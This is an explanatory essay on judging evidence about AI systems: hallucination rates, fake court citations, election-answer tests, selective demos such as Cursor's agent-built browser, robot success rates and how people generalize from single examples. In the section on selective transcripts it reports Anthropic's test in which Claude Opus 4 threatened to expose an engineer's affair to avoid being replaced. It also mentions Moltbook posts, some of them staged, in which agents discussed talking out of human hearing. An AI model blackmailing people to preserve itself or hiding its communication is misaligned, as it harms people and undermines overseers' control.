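In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1. The correct date is in autumn. They explain such errors partly by the first stage of training and partly by how researchers score models.

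In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a vast body of text. It learns spelling, date formats and the layout of legal citations well because they follow patterns that recur constantly. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that was missing from its training text. It can still write a well-formed sentence about that birthday, which is why its false statements are as fluent as its true ones.

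Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing the writing of true statements with the task of recognizing them. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true and half of them plausible errors picked at random. Let V be the number of possible true statements and E the number of possible errors. The model sorts the pile by labeling a statement true if it gives that statement a probability above 1/E. If it mislabels a share m of the pile, then

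share of errors in the text it writes ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

Here δ is the gap between how often the model writes the statements it labels true and how often those statements occur in the training text. Ordinary training tends to keep this gap small.

Suppose the model has no information about someone's birthday and gives all 365 days the same probability. One date is right and 364 are wrong, so V = 1 and E = 364. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every date an error. It mislabels the half of the examples that are true, so m = 1/2, and δ is 0. The formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7 percent. A random guess is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also about 99.7 percent.

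An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), estimated how often a model will be in this position by looking at facts that appear only once in the training text. Many such facts suggest that many others never appear at all, just as a survey that records many species only once has probably missed others. If 20 percent of birthdays appear exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

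Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the usual scoring discourages it. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30 percent chance of being right therefore scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers who tune their models to score well on these tests are therefore rewarding guessing.

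"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, with 1 point for a correct answer and a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper mistakenly prints 2). A model that is 60 percent sure would then lose 0.6 points on average by guessing, and one that is 80 percent sure would gain 0.2.

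The first part of the argument is a theorem about models before the later training, but a finished chatbot can decline to answer or search the web. The second part shows that the usual scoring rewards guessing, but doesn't measure how much of the hallucination in current chatbots comes from that incentive. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which might prefer to blame the whole field's benchmarks, though anyone can check the scoring rules.

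### Glue and rocks

Guessing does not explain two of the most famous AI errors. In May 2024, soon after Google introduced AI Overviews, one of these summaries advised a user to mix an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off. Another said that geologists recommend eating "at least one small rock a day".

The Daily Dot's *Google’s news AI search pulls answers from decade-old Reddit troll post* traced the glue to an 11-year-old comment on the discussion site Reddit, whose writer favored Elmer's school glue. The rock advice came almost word for word from a 2021 headline in The Onion, a satirical newspaper, according to The A.V. Club's *Google’s AI really is that stupid, feeds people answers from The Onion*. An Overview that gave black as the color of the CIA's highlighters was repeating an Onion joke from 2005. (A Business Insider writer made the glue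 pizza and ate it.)

These answers count as hallucinations in the broad sense, because the system presented falsehoods as fact. But it took the falsehoods from a page that seemed to answer the question, failing to recognize a joke, rather than inventing them. Kalai and colleagues list a similar cause of error, "garbage in, garbage out", though they mean falsehoods in the training text rather than in search results. Teaching a model to admit ignorance would not have prevented the glue answer, since the system had a source. Better judgment of sources would have prevented it, but doesn't help a model answering from memory.

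Fortune (2024) reported in June that the glue advice was still appearing, and 9to5Google found that AI Overviews had begun repeating it from news articles about the original answer. A second screenshot of the same mistake may therefore result from publicity about the first, in which case it is not independent evidence of how often the system gives bad advice.

### Invented court cases

The best-known invented sources come from *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist, including "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines". When the court and the airline questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their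 firm $5,000. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that the judge punished them for failing to check the citations and then defending them, not merely for the original error.

Castel attached the Varghese opinion to the ruling as a warning. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, added the opinion's full text and linked the citations inside it, which led to other fake cases. They removed the text within days, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

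Damien Charlotin, who teaches law and data analysis in Paris, started a public database of such cases in April 2025. It held 129 the following month, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*. It held 1,455 by May 17, 2026, and 2,334 on November 23, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. A separate British list has grown even faster. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) recalls knowing of two or three cases in February 2025 and now lists 100, some of which are only suspected cases. Lee, a barrister, acknowledges having wrongly expected that better technology would make this a minor problem by now.

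### Incident counts and error rates

The lists do show that the problem persists. They don't show whether the technology has improved, because the number of reported incidents depends on four things:

reported incidents = uses × error rate × chance of detection × chance of publicity

For court filings, the uses are filings that someone prepared with AI, and the error rate is the share of those that contain hallucinated material. Detection means that an opponent or judge notices. Publicity means that the court writes about it and the decision reaches the list. Suppose that the error rate halves while use quadruples:

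| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Filings prepared with AI | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Error rate | 2% | 1% |
| Filings with errors | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Chance of detection | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of publicity | 50% | 50% |
| Reported incidents | 100 | 200 |

If the number of filings quadruples while the share containing an error falls from 2 to 1 percent, bad filings double from 2,000 to 4,000, and so do reports of them. A lawyer choosing a tool should care about the lower error rate, but a court has good reason to care about the total because it has to deal with every bad filing.

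All four factors can change at once. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96 percent of law students with summer jobs at firms said they used AI at work, up from 80 percent a year earlier. Detection probably improved after the Mata case taught lawyers to check their opponents' citations. If the chance of detection rose from 10 to 40 percent, reports would quadruple with no change in the models or in how people used them. Worldwide press attention also brings a database referrals, and Charlotin has better coverage of the United States because court records there are easier to get.

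Even careful counts differ by source. According to UNC Law Library, in early June 2026 Charlotin's database had 1,058 American cases, while Lexis had put its warning notice on 889 and Westlaw on 797. None of the three counts includes errors that nobody caught or that no court mentioned.

The same caution applies when the count falls. Robert gives Charlotin's figures for 2026 as 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin credits most of the decline to better models and tools. That is plausible, because use has almost certainly grown, so reports could fall only if at least one of the other factors fell. But that factor might be detection. A judge can discover that a case does not exist by looking it up, while anyone who doesn't read the opinion may miss a misleading account of a real case.

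The latest quarters are probably incomplete too. The database grew by 879 cases between May 17 and November 23. If the second quarter's cases were spread evenly over its three months, only about 700 of the added cases date from after May 17, which suggests that Charlotin also added well over 100 older cases during that period. The third quarter's count of 376 may rise in the same way.

### Rates from a sample of questions

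To measure an error rate, researchers need to choose the questions before seeing the answers and count every answer. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, from Princeton's technology policy center (CITP), describes such a test. The researchers gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations against legal databases. Early versions of GPT-4o did much better than GPT-3.5, but the later GPT-5.1 invented 6.57 percent of its citations, a statistically significant decline in performance. A growing list of court cases could not have revealed either change. GPT-5.1 is now an old model, so the result is compatible with Charlotin's view that models improved in 2026.

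Several groups tested chatbots on voting before the American midterm elections of November 2026. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) is a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches disinformation. The study tested six models in June with questions about ten states and collected 2,400 answers in English and Spanish. Of the English answers to ordinary voter questions, 71 percent were accurate and complete, 16 percent left out something important, and 12 percent were outdated or wrong. Meta's model twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

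GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89 percent of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash 84 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 64 percent. With 150 English answers per model, the difference between GPT-5.5 and Gemini could easily be due to chance, but the 25-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude is too large for that. The researchers queried every model except Meta's through a developer interface, which may lack safeguards that the consumer products have. They asked each question only once and chose states with recent rule changes or disputes. They warn against treating the results as an estimate for the whole country.

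### Why the rates disagree

States United's *AI and Elections* reports a much lower rate. In autumn 2025, the nonprofit found factual errors in 6.9 percent of 216 answers from Google's AI and 8.2 percent of 281 from ChatGPT. In January and February 2026, it found none in 402 answers. By contrast, a study by the company Forum AI found a factual error in nearly 36 percent of answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

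| Test of election answers in 2026 | What counted as a failure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| States United, January and February | Factual error | 0% |
| Forum AI, published in May | Factual error | nearly 36% |
| Forum AI, published in May | Problem with accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, June (English) | Outdated or wrong | 12% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, June (English) | Outdated, wrong or incomplete | 29% |

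The first and last rows are very weak evidence that chatbots became far worse within six months, because the tests used different questions, models and definitions. Changing the definition alone moves Forum AI's figure from 36 to 90 percent.

By the rule of three, zero errors in 402 answers would put the error rate below about 0.75 percent. But during the test Google began replacing its written summaries with lists of links, and at least 79 of the 402 answers were such lists, which can't state a false deadline. States United also counted an incomplete answer as accurate if everything in it was true, and ChatGPT left out candidates in 88.9 percent of its answers about who was running for governor. The two rounds also covered different sets of states, so the fall from about 7 or 8 percent to zero is only rough evidence of improvement.

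De la Fuente and colleagues also asked leading questions built on false claims about past elections. In English, no model endorsed the false claim more than 4 percent of the time. The models had more trouble with plain questions about current rules, where an answer that was correct for the previous election may now be wrong. The share of accurate and complete answers was 16 points lower in Spanish than in English.

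Some tests count bad citations and others count bad answers. If 6.57 percent of a model's citations are invented, and the errors are independent, a brief with ten citations has a 49 percent chance of containing at least one invented citation. In practice errors probably cluster in certain briefs, which would lower that figure. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which specialized legal research tools hallucinated 17 to 33 percent of the time. That study scored whole answers, while Princeton scored single citations, so the results don't show that those tools are worse than GPT-5.1.

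Tests also differ in how they score a refusal to answer. Suppose one model answers all 100 questions and gets 80 right, while another declines 40, gets 57 right and gets 3 wrong. The first has higher accuracy, at 80 percent to 57, but the second has a lower hallucination rate, at 3 percent of all questions or 5 percent of those it answered. With the three-point penalty for errors that Kalai and colleagues propose, the second model would win by 48 points to 20.

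### The use of incident lists

Incident lists are still useful. A sample of 100 drafting tasks can reveal how often a model invents a case, but not what happens when someone files it. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes Judge Linda Kevins of New York, who warned that such filings waste the other party's and the court's time and money, and may harm the reputation of judges whose names appear on bogus opinions. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers still win despite the hallucinations because they were right on the merits. Records like these show where to put a safeguard, and a serious harm can justify one even if it is very rare.

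Many of those hurt are people without a lawyer, who account for about 60 percent of the American cases in Charlotin's database and 64 percent of the British entries. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted in Willison (2025), points out that most people in the United States cannot afford a lawyer and calls it a scandal that free or cheap AI tools have "betrayed" so many of them. As Lee warns about the British figures, the percentages don't show that people without lawyers make more errors than lawyers do, because nobody knows how many filings each group prepares with AI.

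Charlotin started the database to find out whether hallucinations were an issue, and told Robert, "I don’t think there are that many cases, all things considered." Charlotin has collected more of them than anyone, so that judgment deserves some weight. But it relies on an unknown denominator and assumes that courts catch and report most of the errors.

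## Impressive demos and transcripts

Charlotin's database contains only failures, whereas a demo is an example chosen, usually by the system's maker, to show the system doing something well. A demo can mislead without containing anything false. The presenter may have shown only the best of many outputs, picked a task that suits the system, edited the result, given help that viewers don't see, or counted as a success something that viewers would not.

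### From GPT-2 to Devin

In February 2019 OpenAI introduced GPT-2 with a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. A person wrote the opening and the model wrote the rest, and OpenAI labeled the result "10 tries". Other samples took one try or 25. A model that writes a good story 10 percent of the time has a 65 percent chance of producing at least one in ten tries (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65), so the story did not show that GPT-2 usually wrote that well, but the label let readers work this out. OpenAI also admitted to "meta-cherry-picking", because it had chosen which samples to show.

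The Guardian published an essay in September 2020 under a headline that began "A robot wrote this entire article." According to the newspaper's note, GPT-3 had written eight essays, and the editors had combined the best parts, cutting some lines and rearranging others. This is a much stronger form of selection than picking one whole essay. Suppose each essay has five paragraphs, and each paragraph has an independent 50 percent chance of being good. A single essay then has about a 3 percent chance of being good throughout, and there is a 22 percent chance that at least one of the eight is. If the editors can choose the best version of each paragraph, they have a 98 percent chance of assembling an essay that is good throughout.

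Google's video *Hands-on with Gemini*, from December 2023, left out some human help. In one scene, a man silently makes the gestures for rock, paper and scissors, and the model names the game as if it were watching. Google had given it still images of the three gestures and a typed prompt that included "Hint: it's a game." A note with the video disclosed that Google had shortened the delays and the answers, but the hint appeared only in a separate blog post. Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's leaders, replied that the prompts and outputs were real and that the video illustrated what using such a system could look like. That is a fair defense of the outputs, but many viewers thought they were watching a model follow live video and recognize a game without help, and Google had tested neither.

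Cognition chose a favorable task to demonstrate its coding agent, Devin. In March 2024 it released a video of Devin completing a job from Upwork, a freelancing website. The customer had asked for instructions for running a computer vision program on Amazon's servers. A month later, the programmer Carl Brown pointed out that Cognition had left this request out of the prompt and asked Devin only to get the program running. Brown also found that Devin spent part of the video fixing errors in its own code. Also in March, Cognition published a more informative result, reporting that Devin had solved 79 of 570 problems, or 14 percent, in a standard programming benchmark. At that rate, someone with 20 jobs to choose from would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that Devin could do.

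### Cursor's browser

Outsiders checked a demo from January 2026 much more thoroughly, because Cursor, a company that sells AI coding tools, had published the code behind it. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, announced on X that agents using GPT-5.2 had built a web browser in a week of uninterrupted work, and that it "kind of works". *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the post drew over 6 million views. Truell described more than 3 million lines of code, including a "from-scratch" rendering engine, which turns a page's code into the page a reader sees, and a custom engine for running the JavaScript programs that many pages contain.

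The company's blog post, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, was more cautious. Lin, the engineer behind the project, also used the words "from scratch" in it, but put the length at over a million lines and presented the browser as a test of whether hundreds of agents could work together. Lin also described earlier ways of organizing the agents that had failed, which most demos don't do. With no one in charge, the agents had avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes. Lin wrote of "meaningful progress" and included a video of pages on the screen, but didn't say that the browser worked or explain how to run it. The Decoder nevertheless ran a headline about "a working browser".

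A programmer who posts as embedding-shapes tried to run it two days later, but the code would not compile, meaning it could not be translated into a program that a computer can execute. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reported 34 errors that prevented compilation. The programmer also checked the last 100 commits, or saved changes to the code, and found none that compiled cleanly. He or she acknowledged that Cursor had never explicitly claimed to have a working browser, but argued that such a project should at least compile and display a trivial page.

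Lin replied that the agents sometimes left the code incomplete, and uploaded a newer version that compiled. According to the interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), the agents would have spent much of their time waiting for one another if every commit had to compile, so Cursor let them introduce small errors that other agents would soon repair. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin gave the peak rate as about 1,000 commits an hour, at which 100 commits take six minutes. All 100 versions could be broken if new errors kept arriving, even if agents repaired each error quickly. embedding-shapes's suspicion that the browser had never compiled was probably wrong. But Cursor could easily have marked one version that ran, and until it did, outsiders had to rely on the video.

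The programmer Simon Willison followed the new instructions and got a browser window. In a post also called *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison (2026) reported that Google's home page and his own blog were legible and mostly correct, though a huge plus sign appeared near Google's search button. In the interview a few days later, pages from Wikipedia, CNN and the code-sharing site GitHub were usable but a little slow. JavaScript did not work because an agent had switched off the unfinished JavaScript engine, which Truell had listed among the browser's parts. Jonas Nelle, another Cursor engineer, told Goldman that the browser was not yet a replacement for Chrome.

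A browser was in some ways a favorable task. Lin told Willison that it suited the experiment because browsers are well specified and anyone can see how well they work. The agents could consult the official web standards and compare screenshots of their pages with a correct version, while many large software projects have neither standards to consult nor a correct version for comparison.

### The dispute over "from scratch"

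A commenter called nindalf compared Truell's description with the project's list of outside code libraries. Two of them, html5ever and cssparser, come from Servo, a browser engine that Mozilla started. A third connects programs to QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine. nindalf concluded that Cursor's browser was just Servo "with extra steps".

The claim that the agents had simply wrapped a finished engine went too far. Other programmers who read the code found that it used Servo's libraries for limited jobs, such as splitting a page's code into pieces and matching style rules to them, while agents had written most of the layout code. Willison also took the obvious display errors as evidence against the claim.

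The "from scratch" claim was also wrong, because an outside library handled two common kinds of page layout. Lin told Willison that the agents had picked the libraries themselves, that the instructions hadn't restricted which ones they could use, and that the agents perhaps should have written some of those parts. One agent had apparently brought in QuickJS to avoid waiting for the agents writing the project's own JavaScript engine. Lin later called this an oversight in the instructions and wrote that a later run corrected it with a list of forbidden libraries.

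Software that runs may still be hard to improve. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) rates the code 1.3 out of 5 for ease of maintenance, among the worst 5 percent of the systems the company sees. The company, which sells such analyses, examined the structure of the code and did not test how well the browser displayed pages. It also estimated that people would need about 110 person-years to write that much Rust, the project's programming language. That estimate is based on the amount of code, which can be a very poor guide to what the code does.

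Lin conceded that the first version's design could not have grown into a full browser, and reported that agents reorganized it in a later run. In July, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin (2026) judged that the browser had succeeded as a proof of concept but "fell far short of polished software". Cursor's next experiment had a much clearer standard of success. Agents had to rebuild the database program SQLite from its documentation alone, and Cursor scored the results on tests it had kept from them. With the model Grok 4.5, a new version of the agent system passed 80 percent of the tests in four hours. Cursor had to pause the old version before its second hour. Viewers who had concluded from the browser that the old system could handle any large programming project would have been wrong about SQLite.

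### One person and one agent

Cursor's announcement suggested that building a browser took an enormous number of agents. The publicity so annoyed the programmer embedding-shapes that they tried it with one. In *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex, under the programmer's direction, wrote a basic browser in three days. Its 20,000 lines of Rust used no outside Rust libraries, only the facilities that Windows, macOS and Linux provide for handling text and images. Willison opened the same blog in it and found everything in the right place except for one missing image. Willison counted about 1.6 million lines in Cursor's code, 80 times as many as in the new browser.

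Codex was running GPT-5.2, the same model Cursor had used. embedding-shapes put the cost at about €19, three days' share of a monthly subscription. Software Improvement Group repeated an estimate of several million dollars for Cursor's experiment, but that estimate is based on list prices, which are much higher than what a subscriber pays for the same usage.

The critic's browser was also a demo. It couldn't run JavaScript, and another user found that it displayed Willison's blog and the Hacker News front page unusually well, but that the layout was chaotic on other sites. embedding-shapes agreed that many sites displayed poorly.

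The smaller project shows that the number of agents and lines of code were poor measures of how much Cursor had achieved. It does not show that one agent could have done the work of Cursor's agents, because an experienced programmer guided Codex, whereas nobody steered Cursor's agents during their week. The project also supports part of Cursor's case. Truell overstated how much of the browser was new, and outsiders could not at first confirm that it worked. But AI agents could write a basic browser in January 2026, and some of the best evidence came from one of Cursor's harshest critics.

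### Selective transcripts

A transcript shows only the words that somebody chose to post, though it can seem more trustworthy than a video because those words are exact. A user may spend twenty messages on a story about a machine that longs for freedom, then ask "What do you want?" and share only the last reply. After such a conversation, a reply about freedom is likely whatever the model is like, so readers can learn almost nothing about the model from it. With millions of users, somebody will also get an eerie reply by chance.

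Missing context changed the apparent meaning of a well-known result from May 2025. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4, playing an assistant at an invented company, often threatened to reveal an engineer's affair if the engineer went ahead with replacing it. In one version of the test, it did this in 84 percent of runs. People often repeated the story without explaining that Anthropic had written the emails that revealed the affair and had deliberately left the model only two options, blackmailing the engineer or accepting its replacement. The 84 percent figure is strong evidence of what the model would do in that situation and a good reason to worry about similar ones, but it doesn't measure how often Claude blackmails its users.

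Screenshots from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, had further problems. People were supposed to read the site but leave the posting to their agents. Within days, screenshots spread in which agents discussed how to communicate without humans listening. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, looked into three of the most popular. Two led to the accounts of people who were marketing messaging apps for AI agents, and the third showed a post that didn't exist. Even when an agent did write a post, readers could not see what its owner had told it to write about. The site had about 1.5 million registered agents, so anyone looking for an alarming post had plenty to search through. (The security company Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind them.)

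A link to the whole conversation shows the messages that came before a striking reply, though it may leave out the user's standing instructions to the chatbot. A reader can also ask the final question in several new conversations. If the striking reply never appears again, the earlier messages or luck probably produced it.

### Robot demos that report a success rate

Some recent robot demos come with numbers. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls the company's most capable model of its kind. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. Google DeepMind reported a 96 percent success rate but, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), did not disclose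 the number of attempts, task length or line speed.

A rate is far more informative than a video, but its precision depends on the number of attempts. If the robot succeeded 24 times out of 25, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 80 percent to nearly 100. If it succeeded 960 times out of 1,000, the interval runs from about 95 to 97 percent. The definition of success also matters. If success means placing one bracket correctly and a container needs ten, the robot would fill only 66 percent of containers without a mistake (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66). 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) quotes a reader who thought the other 4 percent was what mattered on an assembly line.

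Google DeepMind also tested the model on more than 200 other tasks. 智东西 reports success rates of 93 percent for closing the lid of a toolbox, 75 percent for moving a hanging cup to a table, and 52 percent for sweeping trash into a dustpan. Viewers who saw a genuine video of the robot succeeding at each task could not tell which one it failed about half the time.

The testing company Artificial Analysis did publish its number of attempts. In its *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), general-purpose language models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practiced every task five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then made ten scored attempts at each task, in scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts.

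If the attempts were independent and equally difficult, the model's true success rate would probably be between 51 and 71 percent. But robots, like chatbots, tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. The total of 61 could come from a model that succeeds at every task about six times in ten, or from one that always succeeds at six of the tasks and almost never at the other four. The difference would matter a great deal to a buyer who needs only one of those tasks. The practice runs matter too, since a model might do worse on its first attempt at an unfamiliar job.

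A simulation may also be easier than the physical world. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) describes a test by the robotics company XDOF in which models control a real two-armed robot. The models attempt each of 16 tasks 30 times, and people label the failed grasps and collisions. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2 percent.

| Test | Setting | Tasks | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's Mercedes-Benz trial | Working production lines | 1 | Not disclosed | 96% |
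| Artificial Analysis | Simulation | 10 | 100 | 61% |
| XDOF | Real robot with two arms | 16 | 480 | 41.2% |

These percentages do not show that Google DeepMind's model is better than OpenAI's, because the two models did different tasks. Google DeepMind and Mercedes-Benz needed a robot that could do one job, while the other two tests cover a range of abilities. Somebody still chose the tasks in all three cases. None of the percentages measures how long a success took or how much damage a failure would do.

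In XDOF's test, GPT-6.2 Astra also became the first model to spread out a T-shirt, after earlier models had failed in all 143 valid attempts. By the rule of three, the earlier models' success rate was probably below about 2 percent. But a model with a 2 percent success rate would have a 45 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts, so one success would be weak evidence of improvement, while twenty would be overwhelming evidence.

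### Demos as early evidence

Tests like these take time to build, whereas a demo can appear within days of a new model's release. OpenAI released the first GPT-6 model, Astra, on September 3, 2026. The following week Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, posted a painting of the Golden Gate Bridge that Astra had made with a cheap robot arm from a reference image. In *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) called the results "astonishingly good" after five iterations. The number is helpful, but it could mean five separate attempts or five rounds of correction. One painting also can't show what else the model could do with a robot arm.

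The painting in September was still a good early sign that general-purpose models were becoming useful for robotics, and it came before most of the results that support this conclusion. In XDOF's test, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41.2 percent, more than double what the first Astra model had scored two months before. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines several robot benchmarks into an index and reports that relative capabilities rose more than ninefold in three months, after rising 2.4-fold in the previous year. Language models now hold the top two places, ahead of every system designed specifically to control robots.

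A demo may come before a benchmark for several reasons. Few people will build a test for an ability that nobody expects a system to have. Benchmarks are also not much use for comparing systems while every system scores zero, but one genuine success shows that a task is possible. A demo can also cover a project too large to repeat hundreds of times, such as writing a browser.

A staged demo can't provide this kind of evidence, even if it later comes true. In 2025 Google released a version of Gemini that could talk about live video, much as the 2023 video had suggested. But Google could have edited together the same scenes even if the product had been ten years away. People are also more likely to remember the demos that came true than the ones that led nowhere, which makes demos seem more reliable as forecasts than they are.

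Cursor's browser was a better guide. Shortly before it appeared, Willison predicted that somebody would build a full browser mostly with AI by 2029. In October 2026 the programmer Senko Rašić asked Claude to build one. He banned ready-made browser engines and copied code, and he left all technical decisions to Claude. At first Claude ran many agents in parallel, but they kept editing the same files, so Rašić told it to work on one feature at a time. Rašić (2026) reports in *AI is building me a web browser* that after seven weeks he was using the browser for everyday reading. It runs JavaScript with its own engine but still has trouble with complex web applications. On a page from the BBC's site, it places all 2,745 elements within two pixels of where Chromium, the software underlying Google's Chrome, puts them. The BBC's site was one of those Rašić had told Claude to get working.

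## How people generalize from one success or failure

People who see an AI system succeed or fail at one task usually draw conclusions about what else it can do. Someone who watched Cursor's agents build a browser may assume that the agents could easily write a calculator app, and someone who saw ChatGPT miscount the r's in "cranberry" may decide not to trust it with a tax return. Such inferences are mostly sound when they are about people. A pupil who can't add 17 and 25 will almost certainly fail at algebra, and one who solves a hard algebra problem can almost certainly add.

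Dreyfuss and Raux call this rule the Ability Model in *Human Learning about AI* (2024). It gives every person or machine a single level of ability and every task a single level of difficulty. Success is stronger evidence of high ability when the task is hard, and failure is stronger evidence of low ability when the task is easy. Models of this kind describe people well enough that most modern school tests use them to estimate students' proficiency.

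To apply the rule to a machine, a person also needs to know which tasks are hard for it. Dreyfuss and Raux suppose that people rely partly on what is hard for humans:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for AI

They call this human projection. With λ = 1, a person assumes that AI finds a task hard exactly when people do.

### One system, two wrong conclusions

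The rule can mislead in both directions. Suppose a reader thinks any system, like any person, is either strong or weak, with equal probability. The system is in fact jagged and succeeds equally often at tasks people find easy and tasks they find hard.

| | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (reader's assumption) | 98% | 80% |
| Weak (reader's assumption) | 80% | 10% |
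| The actual system | 70% | 70% |

Before seeing any example, the reader expects the system to succeed at 89 percent of easy tasks and 45 percent of hard ones. Then the reader sees it fail an easy task. A weak system would fail 20 percent of easy tasks and a strong one only 2 percent, so the reader's estimate of the probability that the system is strong drops to 9 percent. The reader now expects it to succeed at only 16 percent of hard tasks, when the true figure is 70 percent.

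Another reader with the same assumptions sees the same system succeed at a hard task. A strong system is eight times as likely as a weak one to succeed at it, so this reader becomes 89 percent sure the system is strong and expects it to succeed at 96 percent of easy tasks. Anyone who therefore stops checking its easy work will expect 4 errors in every 100 tasks, when the system makes 30.

Seeing both examples doesn't help much, because they nearly cancel out. The reader now expects 88 percent success on easy tasks and 41 percent on hard ones, close to the starting estimates. Even a long record can mislead. After 100 tasks of each kind, with 70 successes on each, a reader who applies Bayes' rule will be practically certain that the system is strong, and so will expect it to succeed at 98 percent of easy tasks, although the system has just failed 30 of the 100. The calculation is correct, but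 neither of the reader's two hypotheses allows for a jagged system. A real person would probably notice that something was wrong, but perhaps not quickly.

### Predicting ChatGPT's answers

Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people think this way, using 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international mathematics test for school students. They measured a problem's human difficulty as the share of adults recruited online who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82 percent correctly in August 2023, compared with 67 percent for the average person. But it failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty, including the easiest. Those scores are long out of date, but the experiment depended only on the system's errors not following human difficulty.

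The researchers then asked 911 people to estimate the chance that ChatGPT had solved each of ten problems, and 222 others to do the same for a randomly chosen person. Accurate estimates earned a bonus. The average estimate for ChatGPT was 80 percent, very close to its actual success rate, but people expected it to get about 90 percent of the easiest problems right and 65 percent of the hardest. For each 10-point increase in a problem's human failure rate, estimates were 3.2 points lower for ChatGPT and 6.6 points lower for a person.

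Next, each participant saw one result on a different problem and revised an estimate for a hard one. Among those judging ChatGPT, 425 saw a failure and 386 saw a success. As the Ability Model predicts, hard successes raised estimates more than easy ones did, and easy failures lowered them more than hard ones did. The researchers estimated that a success on one of the hardest problems added about 13 points more than a success on one of the easiest, while a failure on one of the easiest subtracted only about 5 points more than a failure on one of the hardest.

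The experiment therefore gives better evidence that people overreact to impressive feats than that they overreact to silly mistakes. This may be partly because participants always had to predict performance on a hard problem. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people may also generalize directly between similar tasks, which would strengthen the effect of a success on a hard problem and weaken the effect of a failure on an easy one.

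A user who knows little about an AI system may reasonably start by assuming that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for the system. This may work better than assuming nothing. How well it works depends on how closely the system's errors follow human difficulty, which can differ between models and between subjects.

### Sixty chances to learn

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested whether experience corrects the mistake. Participants assigned 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, to either a person or an AI, and saw whether each choice succeeded. Half were easy "blue" problems, which people solved 78 percent of the time, and half were hard "green" problems, which people solved 23 percent of the time. The AI solved both kinds 66 percent of the time. At the end, participants chose who should solve ten more problems of each color.

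Giving the blue problems to a person and the green ones to the AI was the best choice, with an average of 14.4 correct answers out of 20. Using the AI for everything would give 13.2, and using people for everything would give 10.1. In theory, someone who projects completely would never settle on the best choice, because if the AI looks better than people at one kind of problem, it must also look better at the other.

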